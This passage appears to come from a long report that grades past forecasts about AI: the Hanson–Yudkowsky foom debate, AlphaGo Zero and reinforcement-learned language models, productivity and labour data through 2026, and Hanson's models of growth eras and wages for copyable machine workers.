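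Hanson's claim that AI would need a great deal of computing power is rated "held". Yudkowsky's guess is rated "not yet testable", because it was about the best possible design and nobody knows what that is. He has since said that the field needs so much computing power because of its researchers' limits, not because of a basic fact about computer science. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed. If the amount needed to match GPT-3 halves every eight months from 2020 on, then by about 2031 a 2008 desktop could train an equally good model in a year, although GPT-3 was a long way from a human mind.

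### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side in the 2010s came from Go. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without seeing any human play. For each position, its single neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program then explored what might follow and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training adjusted the network towards those better moves, so the next search started from a stronger network. After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero was superhuman at Go.

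Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero fit his side of the debate much better than Hanson's. The program used none of the Go tactics that people had developed over centuries and taught to children, and it played better as a result. It was also simpler than earlier versions, and one laboratory had built it without a market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, and said it showed that AI could make FOOM-like gains even without improving itself.

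He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself. He wrote that people had still needed centuries to learn the game, and that anyone who now relied on the real world being much harder to learn should write that assumption down and watch for signs that it was wrong.

Hanson answered that the dispute had always been about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as linear regression and methods for sorting lists. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition, but doubted it was anywhere near the last one needed. Most real software combines simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity is the main problem. In *How Different AGI Software*, about an earlier argument with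 Yudkowsky over Go, he had accepted that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference, but said such cases are rare.

Readers of Hanson's 2017 reply found it too defensive. One pointed out that older game programs had needed a lot of built-in knowledge of each game, and that AlphaGo Zero had replaced much of this with a general method. Hanson answered that this advance took the field from N general tools to N + 1.

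Both men had a point. AlphaGo Zero showed that a machine can do without human knowledge when attempts are quick and inexpensive and winning is clearly defined. It played 4.9 million games in those three days. A person playing five a day would need more than 2,600 years to play that many. That much practice is impossible when each attempt means running a clinical trial or managing a company for a year.

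Since 2024, developers have applied part of the same approach to language models. OpenAI's o1 and later models practise on problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer can check. Training then reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. DeepSeek trained one version this way without first showing it any worked solutions. Models trained this way have gone well beyond imitating the average author of their data, as their olympiad results in 2025 showed.

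But unlike AlphaGo Zero, all of them start from human text. Every game of Go has a winner, so a network can learn even from games between two beginners. A network that started at random would never produce a correct mathematical proof, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 words. A model that has read mathematics textbooks might get one attempt in a hundred right, which is enough to start improving. The recent evidence therefore supports Hanson on the need to start from human knowledge, and Yudkowsky on how far a machine can then improve by itself.

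### Does a general model refute Hanson?

Language models were a harder problem for Hanson than Go had been, because they can do many kinds of tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard transformer with a lot of computing power was beating many specialised programs, even without extra training for each task.

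Yudkowsky later said that Hanson hadn't thought something like GPT-3 should exist. On his account, Hanson expected developers to train systems for many separate domains, with little carrying over from one to another. Yudkowsky said he had argued in the debate that people have a visual cortex but no "car design cortex", yet they design cars. He said GPT-3 turned out to be simpler and more general than even he had expected.

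The essayist who scored the debate searched the text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex", and couldn't find this argument. Yudkowsky had made a similar claim, that a machine couldn't match people at a job such as biological research without a mind that could also learn many other jobs. He compared a mind built for only one such job to a global economy that could make toasters but no light bulbs. He was predicting that the machine's abilities would be broad, not that its design would be simple. He had also expected about ten big insights to be enough, but a few insights can still lead to a complicated machine, such as a rocket, which has a great many parts even though the physics behind it fits on a few pages.

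Yudkowsky therefore can't claim to have clearly predicted GPT-3, but that doesn't make Hanson right. In his reply on AlphaGo Zero, Hanson wrote that the best evidence on whether broad intelligence needs complexity would be the actual complexity of broad and powerful systems. The human brain was the only good example at the time, but now there are others.

The answer depends on whether one counts what people wrote or what training produced. People wrote the code that defines a basic transformer, which runs to a few hundred lines, and much larger systems for preparing data and running the chips. Training then produced billions of numbers in months, and these may well amount to thousands of narrow tools, such as one for matching brackets and another for recognising French verbs. Hanson may therefore be right that a capable mind contains many special tools. But people did not have to write those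 tools themselves, and a forecast of how long AI will take should depend on how much people have to build.

Hanson was slow to change his view. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he told Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools, not agents with general goals. This fairly described most software then in use. Three years later, the leading developers sell general models that can work on an assignment for hours, although people still choose the assignment and limit what the model may do.

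### What is left of the toolbox

AI in 2025 and 2026 still looks like a set of special tools in three ways. First, its abilities are very uneven. The models in METR's latest tests were much better at long programming tasks than at work that required judgment. Second, developers have to create training problems for each kind of work, and progress has been fastest where answers are easiest to check. Third, performance depends heavily on the software around the model, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

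All this would have surprised someone who expected one algorithm to master everything at once. But it is weaker evidence for Hanson than it looks, because people are uneven too, and need training and equipment for particular jobs. If abilities were separate tools, we wouldn't expect a model that improved at chemistry to improve at law as well. Yet scores in different subjects tend to rise together, which is why Epoch can usefully combine dozens of tests into one index. Nobody prepared GPT-4 for Caplan's labour economics exam, and the software that helped GPT-6 Astra wasn't specific to one game.

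Models can now also make tools. If Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, it can write much of the special-purpose software that a new task needs. The lack of many such tools is then less of an obstacle than it was when people had to build every one.

The claim that intelligence needs many tools and no general method is rated "leaning against". Later events could still reverse that rating, because the parts that remain may be the hard ones. In the example of 10,000 parts completed at 50 a year, if general training has supplied 95% of them, the other 500 would take ten years at the old pace. But if those 500 include manual skill, sound judgment about research and the ability to keep learning on the job, people might complete only five a year, and the work would still take a century.

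## Has AI changed the economy as little as predicted?

Firms can use the abilities AI already has without waiting for the missing ones, so AI could change the economy long before it reaches human level. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson predicted that AI would still need decades to have a big economic impact, such as one large enough to show in the main statistics on GDP growth or workforce participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one). He knew that millions of people already paid about $10 a month for language models and spent many hours using them, but he meant a vastly larger impact.

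"Decades" means at least two, so if the count starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, neither statistic should show a clear effect of AI before about 2042.

### Why the gains should come late

Hanson argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam, electricity or the personal computer. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists three features of such technologies: they spread widely, they lead to many further inventions and changes in how firms work, and they keep improving.

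Electricity shows why the second feature takes so long. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through belts and shafts. An owner who only replaced the engine with an electric motor saved some energy. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But that often required a new building, new routines and managers who knew how to run them. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but American factories didn't see their big productivity gains from electricity until the 1920s.

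Hanson thinks the same happened with the internet. Economists who knew this history said in the late 1990s that the internet would take a long time to produce economic benefits, and he considers them basically right. He added that he wasn't following the technical details of AI closely this time and didn't need to. He is relying entirely on the outside view, which works only if people have to do the reorganising for AI, as they did for earlier technologies.

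Cowen's argument from slow sectors explains how a technology can improve enormously while growth barely changes. Suppose an economy spends $50 on things AI can make cheaper and $50 on everything else. If AI cuts the price of the first group by 90% and people buy three times as much of it, they spend only $15 on it, and its share of spending falls from 50% to 23%. A further 10% improvement in that sector would then make the whole economy about 2.3% more productive, compared with about 5% at the start.

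Cowen also pointed out that North American growth has rarely been far from 2% a year, through several centuries of new technology. He couldn't fully explain this, and he advised others who couldn't explain it to distrust forecasts very far from 2%. His own guess of an extra half a percentage point a year would, after thirty years, make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been.

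### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu's estimate is much lower. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, and the change is fairly small, then:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital can't explain. As *contra acemoglu on ai* explains, the first input comes from two earlier studies. One found that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and the other that using it would be worthwhile for 23% of those. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. Acemoglu's first draft, from 2024, put the average saving at about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so the saving is about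 15.4% of that total. The productivity gain is 4.6% × 15.4%, or 0.71%.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, pointed out that this figure is easy to misread. It is the total over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The post said that an increase of 0.71 percentage points in the growth rate, ten times as much, was plausible. Acemoglu then lowered the total to less than 0.55%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there may be no clear measure of success to learn from. His estimate for GDP is higher, at 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years, because firms would also invest more.

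The formula can give a larger answer with different inputs. If AI could help with half of all tasks, firms used it for half of those, and it cut the cost of the tasks they used it for by 30%, the gain would be 7.5% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. Acemoglu's inputs describe what AI could do in about 2023, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

A more basic objection, in *contra acemoglu on ai*, is that a paper meant to cover AI's effect on the whole economy shouldn't set aside the ways in which that effect could be largest. The formula measures the saving on tasks people already do. It leaves out new products, as well as research that makes every later year more productive. An estimate made in 1900 of what electric motors would save in existing factories would likewise have left out new products such as the washing machine.

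### Automation in American jobs

Hanson's ratings of how automated American jobs are come from a study he did before language models became popular. He reasoned that if an automation revolution had started, the ratings should show traces of it. For *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) collected 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They also used 251 other features of those jobs from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. *Economics Letters* published a short version of the paper in 2020.

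"Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis" looked for three signs of a revolution and found none: a rise in the average level of automation, a change in which kinds of jobs were most automated, and a link between increases in automation and changes in pay or employment. The 25 most useful job features explained about 55% of the variation in automation. The best predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which describes a factory line far better than deep learning.

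Two published measures of how vulnerable each job was to future automation predicted which jobs were already automated. Together with pay and employment, they explained about 15% of the variation in automation between jobs, but they added little once the 25 ordinary features were included. The measures largely described what older machines had already done, though the forecasters who made them may have thought they were predicting the effects of AI.

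Jobs had changed in one way, with their features becoming more suitable for automation by enough to raise automation by about a third of a standard deviation. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, his post on the published version, Hanson suggests that this happened because nearby tasks had been automated.

The test has two weaknesses. The study has fewer than two reports per job over twenty years, so it can't show much about how any one job changed. The experts' idea of a highly automated job may also have shifted. An office that seemed very automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary in 2019. Hanson acknowledges in his post *Automation* that automation could therefore have increased greatly without appearing in the ratings.

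In an independent check that doesn't depend on ratings, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked employment in the occupations that writers on automation most often name as doomed, using data from 1999 onward and projections to 2029. It found little support for a general acceleration of job losses. This is good evidence against the claims of the 2010s, such as Frey and Osborne's warning about 47% of jobs.

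Scholl and Hanson's study is much weaker evidence about language models, which hardly any firm used before 2020. Hanson added a note in May 2025 that five more years of data hadn't changed the results much, but that extends the study only to about 2024. Scholl and Hanson also went too far when they concluded that workers have little to fear if a revolution does come. Past automation usually took over only some of a worker's tasks. A technology that could do nearly all of them might affect pay very differently.

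### Growth from building AI

The most impressive recent figure seems to contradict Hanson. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter.

Much of the increase came from building AI rather than using it. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that business investment apart from housing grew at a rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. A data centre counts towards GDP when it is built, even if it is never used profitably.

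Imports reduce this effect. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in Ohio and $6 billion of that goes on chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so American GDP rises by $4 billion. Rainey notes that imports of AI-related goods surged that quarter and held growth back.

Construction also adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. The four largest builders planned to spend about $315 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, which is roughly 1% of American GDP. If half of that increase goes to foreign sites and imported equipment, building AI adds about half a percentage point to growth in 2026. If their spending stays at the 2026 level in 2027, it will add nothing to growth that year.

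The boom may also be displacing other construction. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Rainey attributes this to data centres displacing home building, while Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes it to high mortgage rates. Both could be true, since heavy borrowing by AI companies can help keep interest rates high.

Growth in a single quarter is poor evidence. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). For 2025 as a whole it was 2.1%, and in September the Federal Reserve expected 2.3% for 2026, according to *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (MFD.RU, 2026). Both figures are below the average of about 3% since 1947, although the workforce grew faster for much of that period.

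The first estimate of US growth in the third quarter was 3.4%, later revised up to 4.3%. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) explains that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new data on software prices. Statisticians calculate how much software firms bought by dividing their spending on it by its price, so a lower price raises the estimated quantity. The 0.9-point revision to growth was almost twice the yearly effect that Cowen predicts for AI, and another estimate was due on 23 December.

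This growth comes close to refuting Hanson's literal words, because AI already affects GDP growth enough for economists to mention it in their quarterly reports. But he was arguing that firms take decades to get value out of a new technology, and a construction boom doesn't show that firms are already doing so with AI. Railways and fibre-optic cables also raised investment long before they changed how most people worked. The better test is whether people who use AI produce more.

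### Growth from using it

If they do, output per hour of work should rise faster. The figures below cover American businesses outside farming, except the first, which is a broader long-run average.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | About 2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
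| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6% |

The first figure comes from MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* and the others from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* confirms the growth over the latest year. The Tribune's figures predate the upward revision to GDP, which would add perhaps a quarter of a percentage point to that year's growth.

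Productivity has grown 0.7 points a year faster since 2019 than it did in the twelve years before. AI is not clearly the cause, because this period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, when many low-paid workers lost their jobs and firms moved much of their work online. If AI had since become an important cause, growth in the latest year should be noticeably faster than in the rest of the period, and it isn't. AI may still have helped, because productivity growth might otherwise have slowed once the effects of the pandemic faded.

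An effect as small as Cowen's estimate of half a point a year would be very hard to detect. Suppose annual productivity growth typically differs from its long-run average by 1.3 points, and that the years are independent. The average over n years is then uncertain by about 1.3/√n points. An extra half point a year would be twice that uncertainty only after (2 × 1.3/0.5)², or about 27, years. By the same calculation, an extra two points would stand out in under two years, and Acemoglu's 0.07 would take well over a thousand. If Cowen is right about the size of the effect, Hanson is almost certainly right that the main statistics won't show it for decades.

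Experiments on particular tasks have found much bigger effects. Baily and colleagues cite studies in which call-centre staff became 14% more productive with AI and programmers finished a task about 56% faster. But a 14% gain on work that accounts for 1% of the economy adds just 0.14% to output, and only if the time saved goes into more work and nothing else limits the firm's output.

Companies report something similar. In the 2025 report that Baily and colleagues quote, McKinsey found that more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall profit, although many reported lower costs in particular departments. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at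 37%. The two reports seem to measure different sizes of effect, so 37% isn't necessarily an improvement on 2025. But if installing AI were enough to raise profits, the share of firms reporting an effect should have risen as more large firms expanded their use of agents.

Most American firms don't use AI in their own operations. The share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the Census Bureau's regular survey, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it by about 2031. The survey gives a small shop as much weight as a company with thousands of employees, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is probably higher.

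### Wages, hours and young workers

Denmark has the best data on what happens to workers, because its government records everyone's earnings and employer. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used these records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven occupations that chatbots should affect, such as programming, accounting and teaching. They linked the answers to the official records and compared how pay and hours changed for people who did and didn't use chatbots, and for workplaces that did and didn't encourage their use.

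The average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the study was large enough to rule out effects above 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Only 3 to 7% of the productivity gain went into their pay, so someone who saved 3% of the week would have earned 0.1 to 0.2% more.

This result supports Hanson, because many people in these exposed occupations had already started using the technology. But the study ends in 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot, so we can't infer from it what agents that work for hours will do. Collective agreements also set many wages in Denmark, so pay there may respond slowly.

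Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab studied the whole US labour market in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They compared how fast workers moved between occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how fast they did so in the years after computers and the internet arrived, and found no clear disruption. Such a broad measure would reveal a wave of job losses, but it could easily miss a problem confined to one age group.

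Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford think they have found a problem among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Their 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations were doing much better. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the gap had reached 19%.

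Critics doubt that AI caused the gap, which began to open in late 2022, when few firms had changed anything because of ChatGPT. Interest rates were rising, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back. The Stanford economists tried to allow for this by comparing jobs within the same firm in the same month, so that a firm's troubles wouldn't distort the result. But this doesn't help if the firm responded to those troubles by no longer hiring junior programmers in particular.

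The update makes AI a more plausible cause of the gap than it was in 2025. If the gap came only from the hiring mistakes of 2021, it should have started to close by now, but it seems to have widened, although changes in method between versions may explain part of that. AI could also affect hiring before it can do the work well, if managers stop hiring beginners because they expect not to need them.

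Even so, a gap of this size would barely show in the statistics Hanson chose. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the workforce and a quarter of them are in the most exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall is about 0.4% of all jobs. The effect on participation is smaller still, because most of those people will take other jobs or keep looking. Hiring and layoffs across the economy were about the same in September 2026 as in August. Hanson can be right about the averages even if a graduate who can't find a programming job has good reason to say that AI has changed the economy.

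Workers' share of output did fall to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share has been falling for about 25 years, so AI can't be the main reason, though the drop would be consistent with the owners of AI taking most of the gains.

### Could it be faster this time?

The best reply to Hanson accepts that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies but argues that it will do so faster. His post quotes the business researcher Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to spread more quickly than steam or electricity because people can access it online and use it in ordinary language. Early adoption supports McAfee's view. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39% of American adults under 65 were using it two years after the first popular product came out. The internet had reached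 only 20% after two years, and the personal computer 20% after three.

Hanson answered that adding economic value takes much more than using language and being online, and that many firms have found it hard. Both men can be right, as the example of the factories shows. Replacing the steam engine was the quick part, and most people who use chatbots today have done something similar. They write the same reports for the same meetings, but faster. Quick adoption shortens the first stage, but we don't yet know whether it also shortens the second.

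Productivity may even fall at first. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces 100 units a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its processes around AI, and for two years it produces 95 units a year with the same staff. Then the new processes start working and output rises to 110. The redesign is an investment, like a new machine, but statisticians mostly don't count it as one. They therefore record a 5% fall in productivity followed by a large rise. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve.

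The J-curve means that disappointing figures now don't rule out large gains soon. It also makes the optimists' case harder to test, because they can explain both a fall and a rise. So far the national figures show no dip to explain. Hanson also expects large gains eventually, so the two sides disagree only about whether they will take a few years or a few decades.

AI could shorten the wait by doing the reorganising itself, which no earlier technology could do. Language models can already study a firm's procedures and write new software for them. One reader of Hanson's post expected AI to do some of this work eventually but thought that was a long way off. It is closer now that models write most of the code at a leading AI company. Still, reorganising a firm also means persuading people to give up their budgets, habits and sometimes their jobs. Cowen told an AI enthusiast that sitting in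 on a university's Faculty Senate meeting could convince him that such changes are slow.

AI could also speed up research. Baily and colleagues distinguish three kinds of invention. Some, like the light bulb, make people more productive once, and growth returns to normal when everyone has them. Others, like the electric dynamo, keep growth higher for longer because they lead to many other inventions. A third kind, like the microscope, makes research itself more productive, which can keep growth higher for good. They think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, so its effect could eventually be much larger than Acemoglu's formula allows. But they expect firms to take a long time to integrate it.

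Cowen also argued that market prices didn't reflect expectations of a very rapid transformation. A reader of Hanson's post made the same point in 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. Investors have since discussed valuing it at more than four times as much, which weakens the argument. But a company's value mostly reflects its own expected profits. If investors expected the whole economy to grow much faster, they would have less reason to save for a much richer future, and interest rates after inflation should rise sharply. Borrowing did become more expensive in 2026, but consumer prices were also rising at 3.8% a year in October, and inflation is a simpler explanation.

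### What a small effect proves

The evidence on AI use so far supports Hanson's prediction, so its verdict is "leaning for". Cowen's estimate of half a point a year gets the same verdict, although the data would fit anything from no effect to about one point. Hanson's 2016 claim that deep learning couldn't remake the world economy by 2036 is also "leaning for", with ten years left. Acemoglu's estimate is "not yet testable". If AI had caused even a fifth of the 0.7-point rise in productivity growth since 2019, its effect would already be twice what he predicted.

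None of this helps Hanson much against Yudkowsky, who also expected little change in GDP before a takeoff. When he debated takeoff speeds with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky argued that regulation and slow institutions would keep AI out of much of the economy until it was too powerful for that to matter. Cowen believes something very similar about housing, medicine and government but draws a reassuring conclusion.

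Suppose, with invented figures, that Hanson would have given a 98% chance that AI's use would add less than one percentage point a year to American growth through 2026. Yudkowsky might have given 95%, and someone who expected AI to transform the economy within a few years might have given 30%. Growth below that threshold would then favor Hanson over Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 1.03, which is almost no evidence, and over the third forecaster by more than three to one. The slow economic data are therefore evidence mainly against people who predicted fast growth or mass unemployment by now, which Yudkowsky did not.

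Continued slow growth could become a problem for Christiano. He expects world output to double over four years before it ever doubles in one. That requires growth of about 19% a year, and no such growth has begun. If AI gets close to human level while growth is still around 2 or 3%, there will be less and less time for the four-year doubling to come first. The world would then look more like the one Yudkowsky described, in which there is little economic warning. Christiano would have to reply that AI was less capable than it seemed, or that growth was about to rise very quickly.

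AI can also be very capable and useful while having only a small effect on GDP, because GDP counts what people pay, not what they would have been willing to pay. If 100 million people pay $10 a month for something worth $50 to them, they gain $48 billion a year that GDP doesn't count. That is only about 0.15% of the American economy, so including it would not turn a small economic effect into a large one.

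### Readings that would refute it by 2030

The forecasters didn't set thresholds of their own. The ones below are strict enough that ordinary ups and downs are unlikely to meet them.

| Forecast | Reading by the end of 2030 that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Hanson: decades before AI noticeably moves growth | Output per hour grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2027 to 2030, and industries that use AI heavily account for most of the extra growth |
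| Hanson: decades before AI noticeably moves participation | The share of people aged 25 to 54 who work or want work falls by at least three points without a recession, mostly among people from exposed occupations |
| Cowen: half a point of growth a year | The use of AI adds at least 1.5 points a year for several years |
| Acemoglu: 0.71% more productivity over ten years | Gains from the use of AI add up to more than 2% |

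A four-year average of 4% would be nearly double the recent pace. If yearly variation is as assumed earlier, a four-year average is uncertain by about 0.65 points, so a rise of 1.8 points would very rarely happen by chance. The age limits in the second row matter because overall participation falls anyway as the population ages. In the United States, participation in this age group fell by a little more than three points after 2000, over about fifteen years and two recessions.

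The last two rows are harder to judge, since someone has to estimate how much of the growth came from AI. The most convincing evidence would be a large group of firms that reorganised early and pulled ahead of similar firms that didn't. It would also help if data-centre construction levelled off before 2030 and productivity kept accelerating. The growth couldn't then be coming from the building boom, and the change would have taken years rather than the decades Hanson predicted.

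## Do the predictions about life after human-level AI survive the error about its date?

Hanson's forecast of slow economic effects covers only the period in which people still do most of the work. Once machines can replace them, he expects far faster growth than almost any other economist does. We can't test this second forecast yet, but we can ask whether it rests on the same reasoning as his failed extrapolation about dates.

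### Growth in eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked for a simple curve to fit estimates of world output over two million years. The version he preferred has three eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by foraging and every 909 years once they farmed. In a fully industrial economy it would double every 6.3 years. Farming made growth about 246 times faster, and industry made it about a further 144 times faster.

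If another era brings a similar speed-up, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson admitted this sounds fantastic, but thought a forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such an era within a century.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time for industry. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson used 15 years, roughly the figure at the time, and still forecast that output would double every week to every month. But dividing 15 years by his two speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. The range he forecast fits the older doubling time of 6.3 years. According to Open Philanthropy, world output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. The last column below repeats the calculation with this figure rounded to 20 years.

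| | 2000 paper | 2008 article | With 20 years for industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: doubling time | 224,000 years | About 250,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming: doubling time | 909 years | About 900 years | 909 years |
| Industry: doubling time | 6.3 years | About 15 years | 20 years |
| Speed-up from foraging to farming | 246 times | About 250 times | 246 times |
| Speed-up from farming to industry | 144 times | About 60 times | 45 times |
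| Next doubling time at those ratios | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 3 weeks to 3 months | 1 to 5 months |

The figure of 6.3 years now looks doubtful. In Hanson's model, the change from farming to industry is very gradual and reaches its midpoint in 2020. Growth should then be the average of the two eras' rates, or about 5.5% a year, and still rising. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated world growth in 2025 at 3.4%, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). World growth was around 6% in 1965, according to a passage quoted in *Hyperbolic growth*, so it has slowed while the economy has doubled three times.

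Hanson had seen a hint of this problem when he refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The refitted model gave almost the same doubling time for industry but put the midpoint in 2060. He concluded that the model predicted growth rates better than dates. Either the midpoint is decades away, or the growth rate was wrong too.

His dates for the next era have also moved. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson suggested that it might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. Another of his papers cited a median date of around 2025. The 2000 paper gave several possible dates between 2067 and 2120, and more recently he has written of "the next few centuries". No new era had begun by the end of 2025, but a median leaves an even chance of a later start, so this counts only mildly against him.

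Hanson expects growth to speed up across the whole economy rather than in a single machine. In his 2008 article, he argued that even a huge improvement in one sector adds little to total output. Human labor is an exception because every sector needs it, and wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would start doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable change from normal growth, and might then grow a millionfold in two more years.

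### What happens to wages when workers can be copied

The pattern of eras doesn't explain what would cause the next one. For that, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adapted a standard model of economic growth. His argument about wages goes as follows:

1. While machines can do only some jobs, they usually make the people in other jobs more valuable. Mass-produced cars raised the pay of machinists and designers, though they lowered that of saddle makers.
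2. Once a machine can do a person's job equally well, employers won't pay the person more than the machine costs.
3. Training a worker takes years, but copying a trained machine is cheap. Hanson imagined that the first machine might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions and the millionth copy thousands.
4. As long as a copy earns more than it costs, someone can profit by making another. Each new copy competes with the existing workers, so wages fall until that profit disappears.
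5. The cost of a copy falls with the price of computers, and wages fall with it.

In Hanson's model, the fourth step stops when:

yearly wage = price of the computer × (interest rate + yearly rate at which its price falls)

The falling price matters because anyone who buys a computer now loses money by not waiting for a cheaper one. Suppose a computer that can do a person's job costs $10,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. The wage is then about $4,000 a year. Two years later the computer costs $5,000 and the wage is about $2,000. The formula leaves out electricity and repairs, which would add to both wages.

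The same model gives a growth rate:

growth = (general progress + people's weight × population growth + computers' weight × fall in computer prices) / (1 − other capital's weight − computers' weight)

An input's weight measures how much output depends on it. Hanson assumed general progress of 1% a year, population growth of 1.5% a year and a weight of 0.5 for other capital. Today people have a weight of 0.25 and computers 0.02, which gives growth of (1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/0.48, or 4.3% a year. If computers take over people's weight, growth rises to (1 + 9.4)/0.23, or 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. Growth speeds up because computers improve faster than other technology and firms can add machine workers whenever they need them.

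People might keep some jobs because customers want a person. If people kept a weight of 0.05, output would double every 27 months, and human wages could rise again. Otherwise most people couldn't live on their wages. They could still live well if they owned land, shares or machines, whose value would grow about as fast as the economy.

In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) applied this analysis to "uploads or AIs", so the analysis never depended on emulation coming first. The third step fits AI models very well, because a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for. The second step fits them less well, because it suits a technology that becomes competitive in most mental jobs at about the same time. An emulation would do so, since it could do nearly everything the person it was copied from could. AI models are strong in some jobs and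 weak in others, so people in the remaining jobs might see their wages rise for years.

The fourth step also requires competition. If only one developer had a good enough model, it could charge slightly less than a human wage and keep the margin over its running cost. Prices would approach that cost only if rivals offered similar models, so the wage argument depends on Hanson's claim that developers stay close together in capability. It also depends on an adequate supply of chips. Hanson assumed that firms could build machines instantly, but while chips are scarce, buyers bid up the cost of running a copy and wages fall more slowly.

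Caplan rejected the growth forecast in a 2016 post for Econlib, writing that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. One reader replied that emulations would need only hardware, electricity, buildings and a network, and could conduct their politics a thousand times faster than people do. Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck no possible technology could double within a year. Caplan's objection is strong while people still approve the building plans and run the power companies, but much weaker in the world Hanson was describing, where machines do those jobs too. The forecasts of falling wages and very fast growth are both "not yet testable".

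### Christiano's four-year doubling

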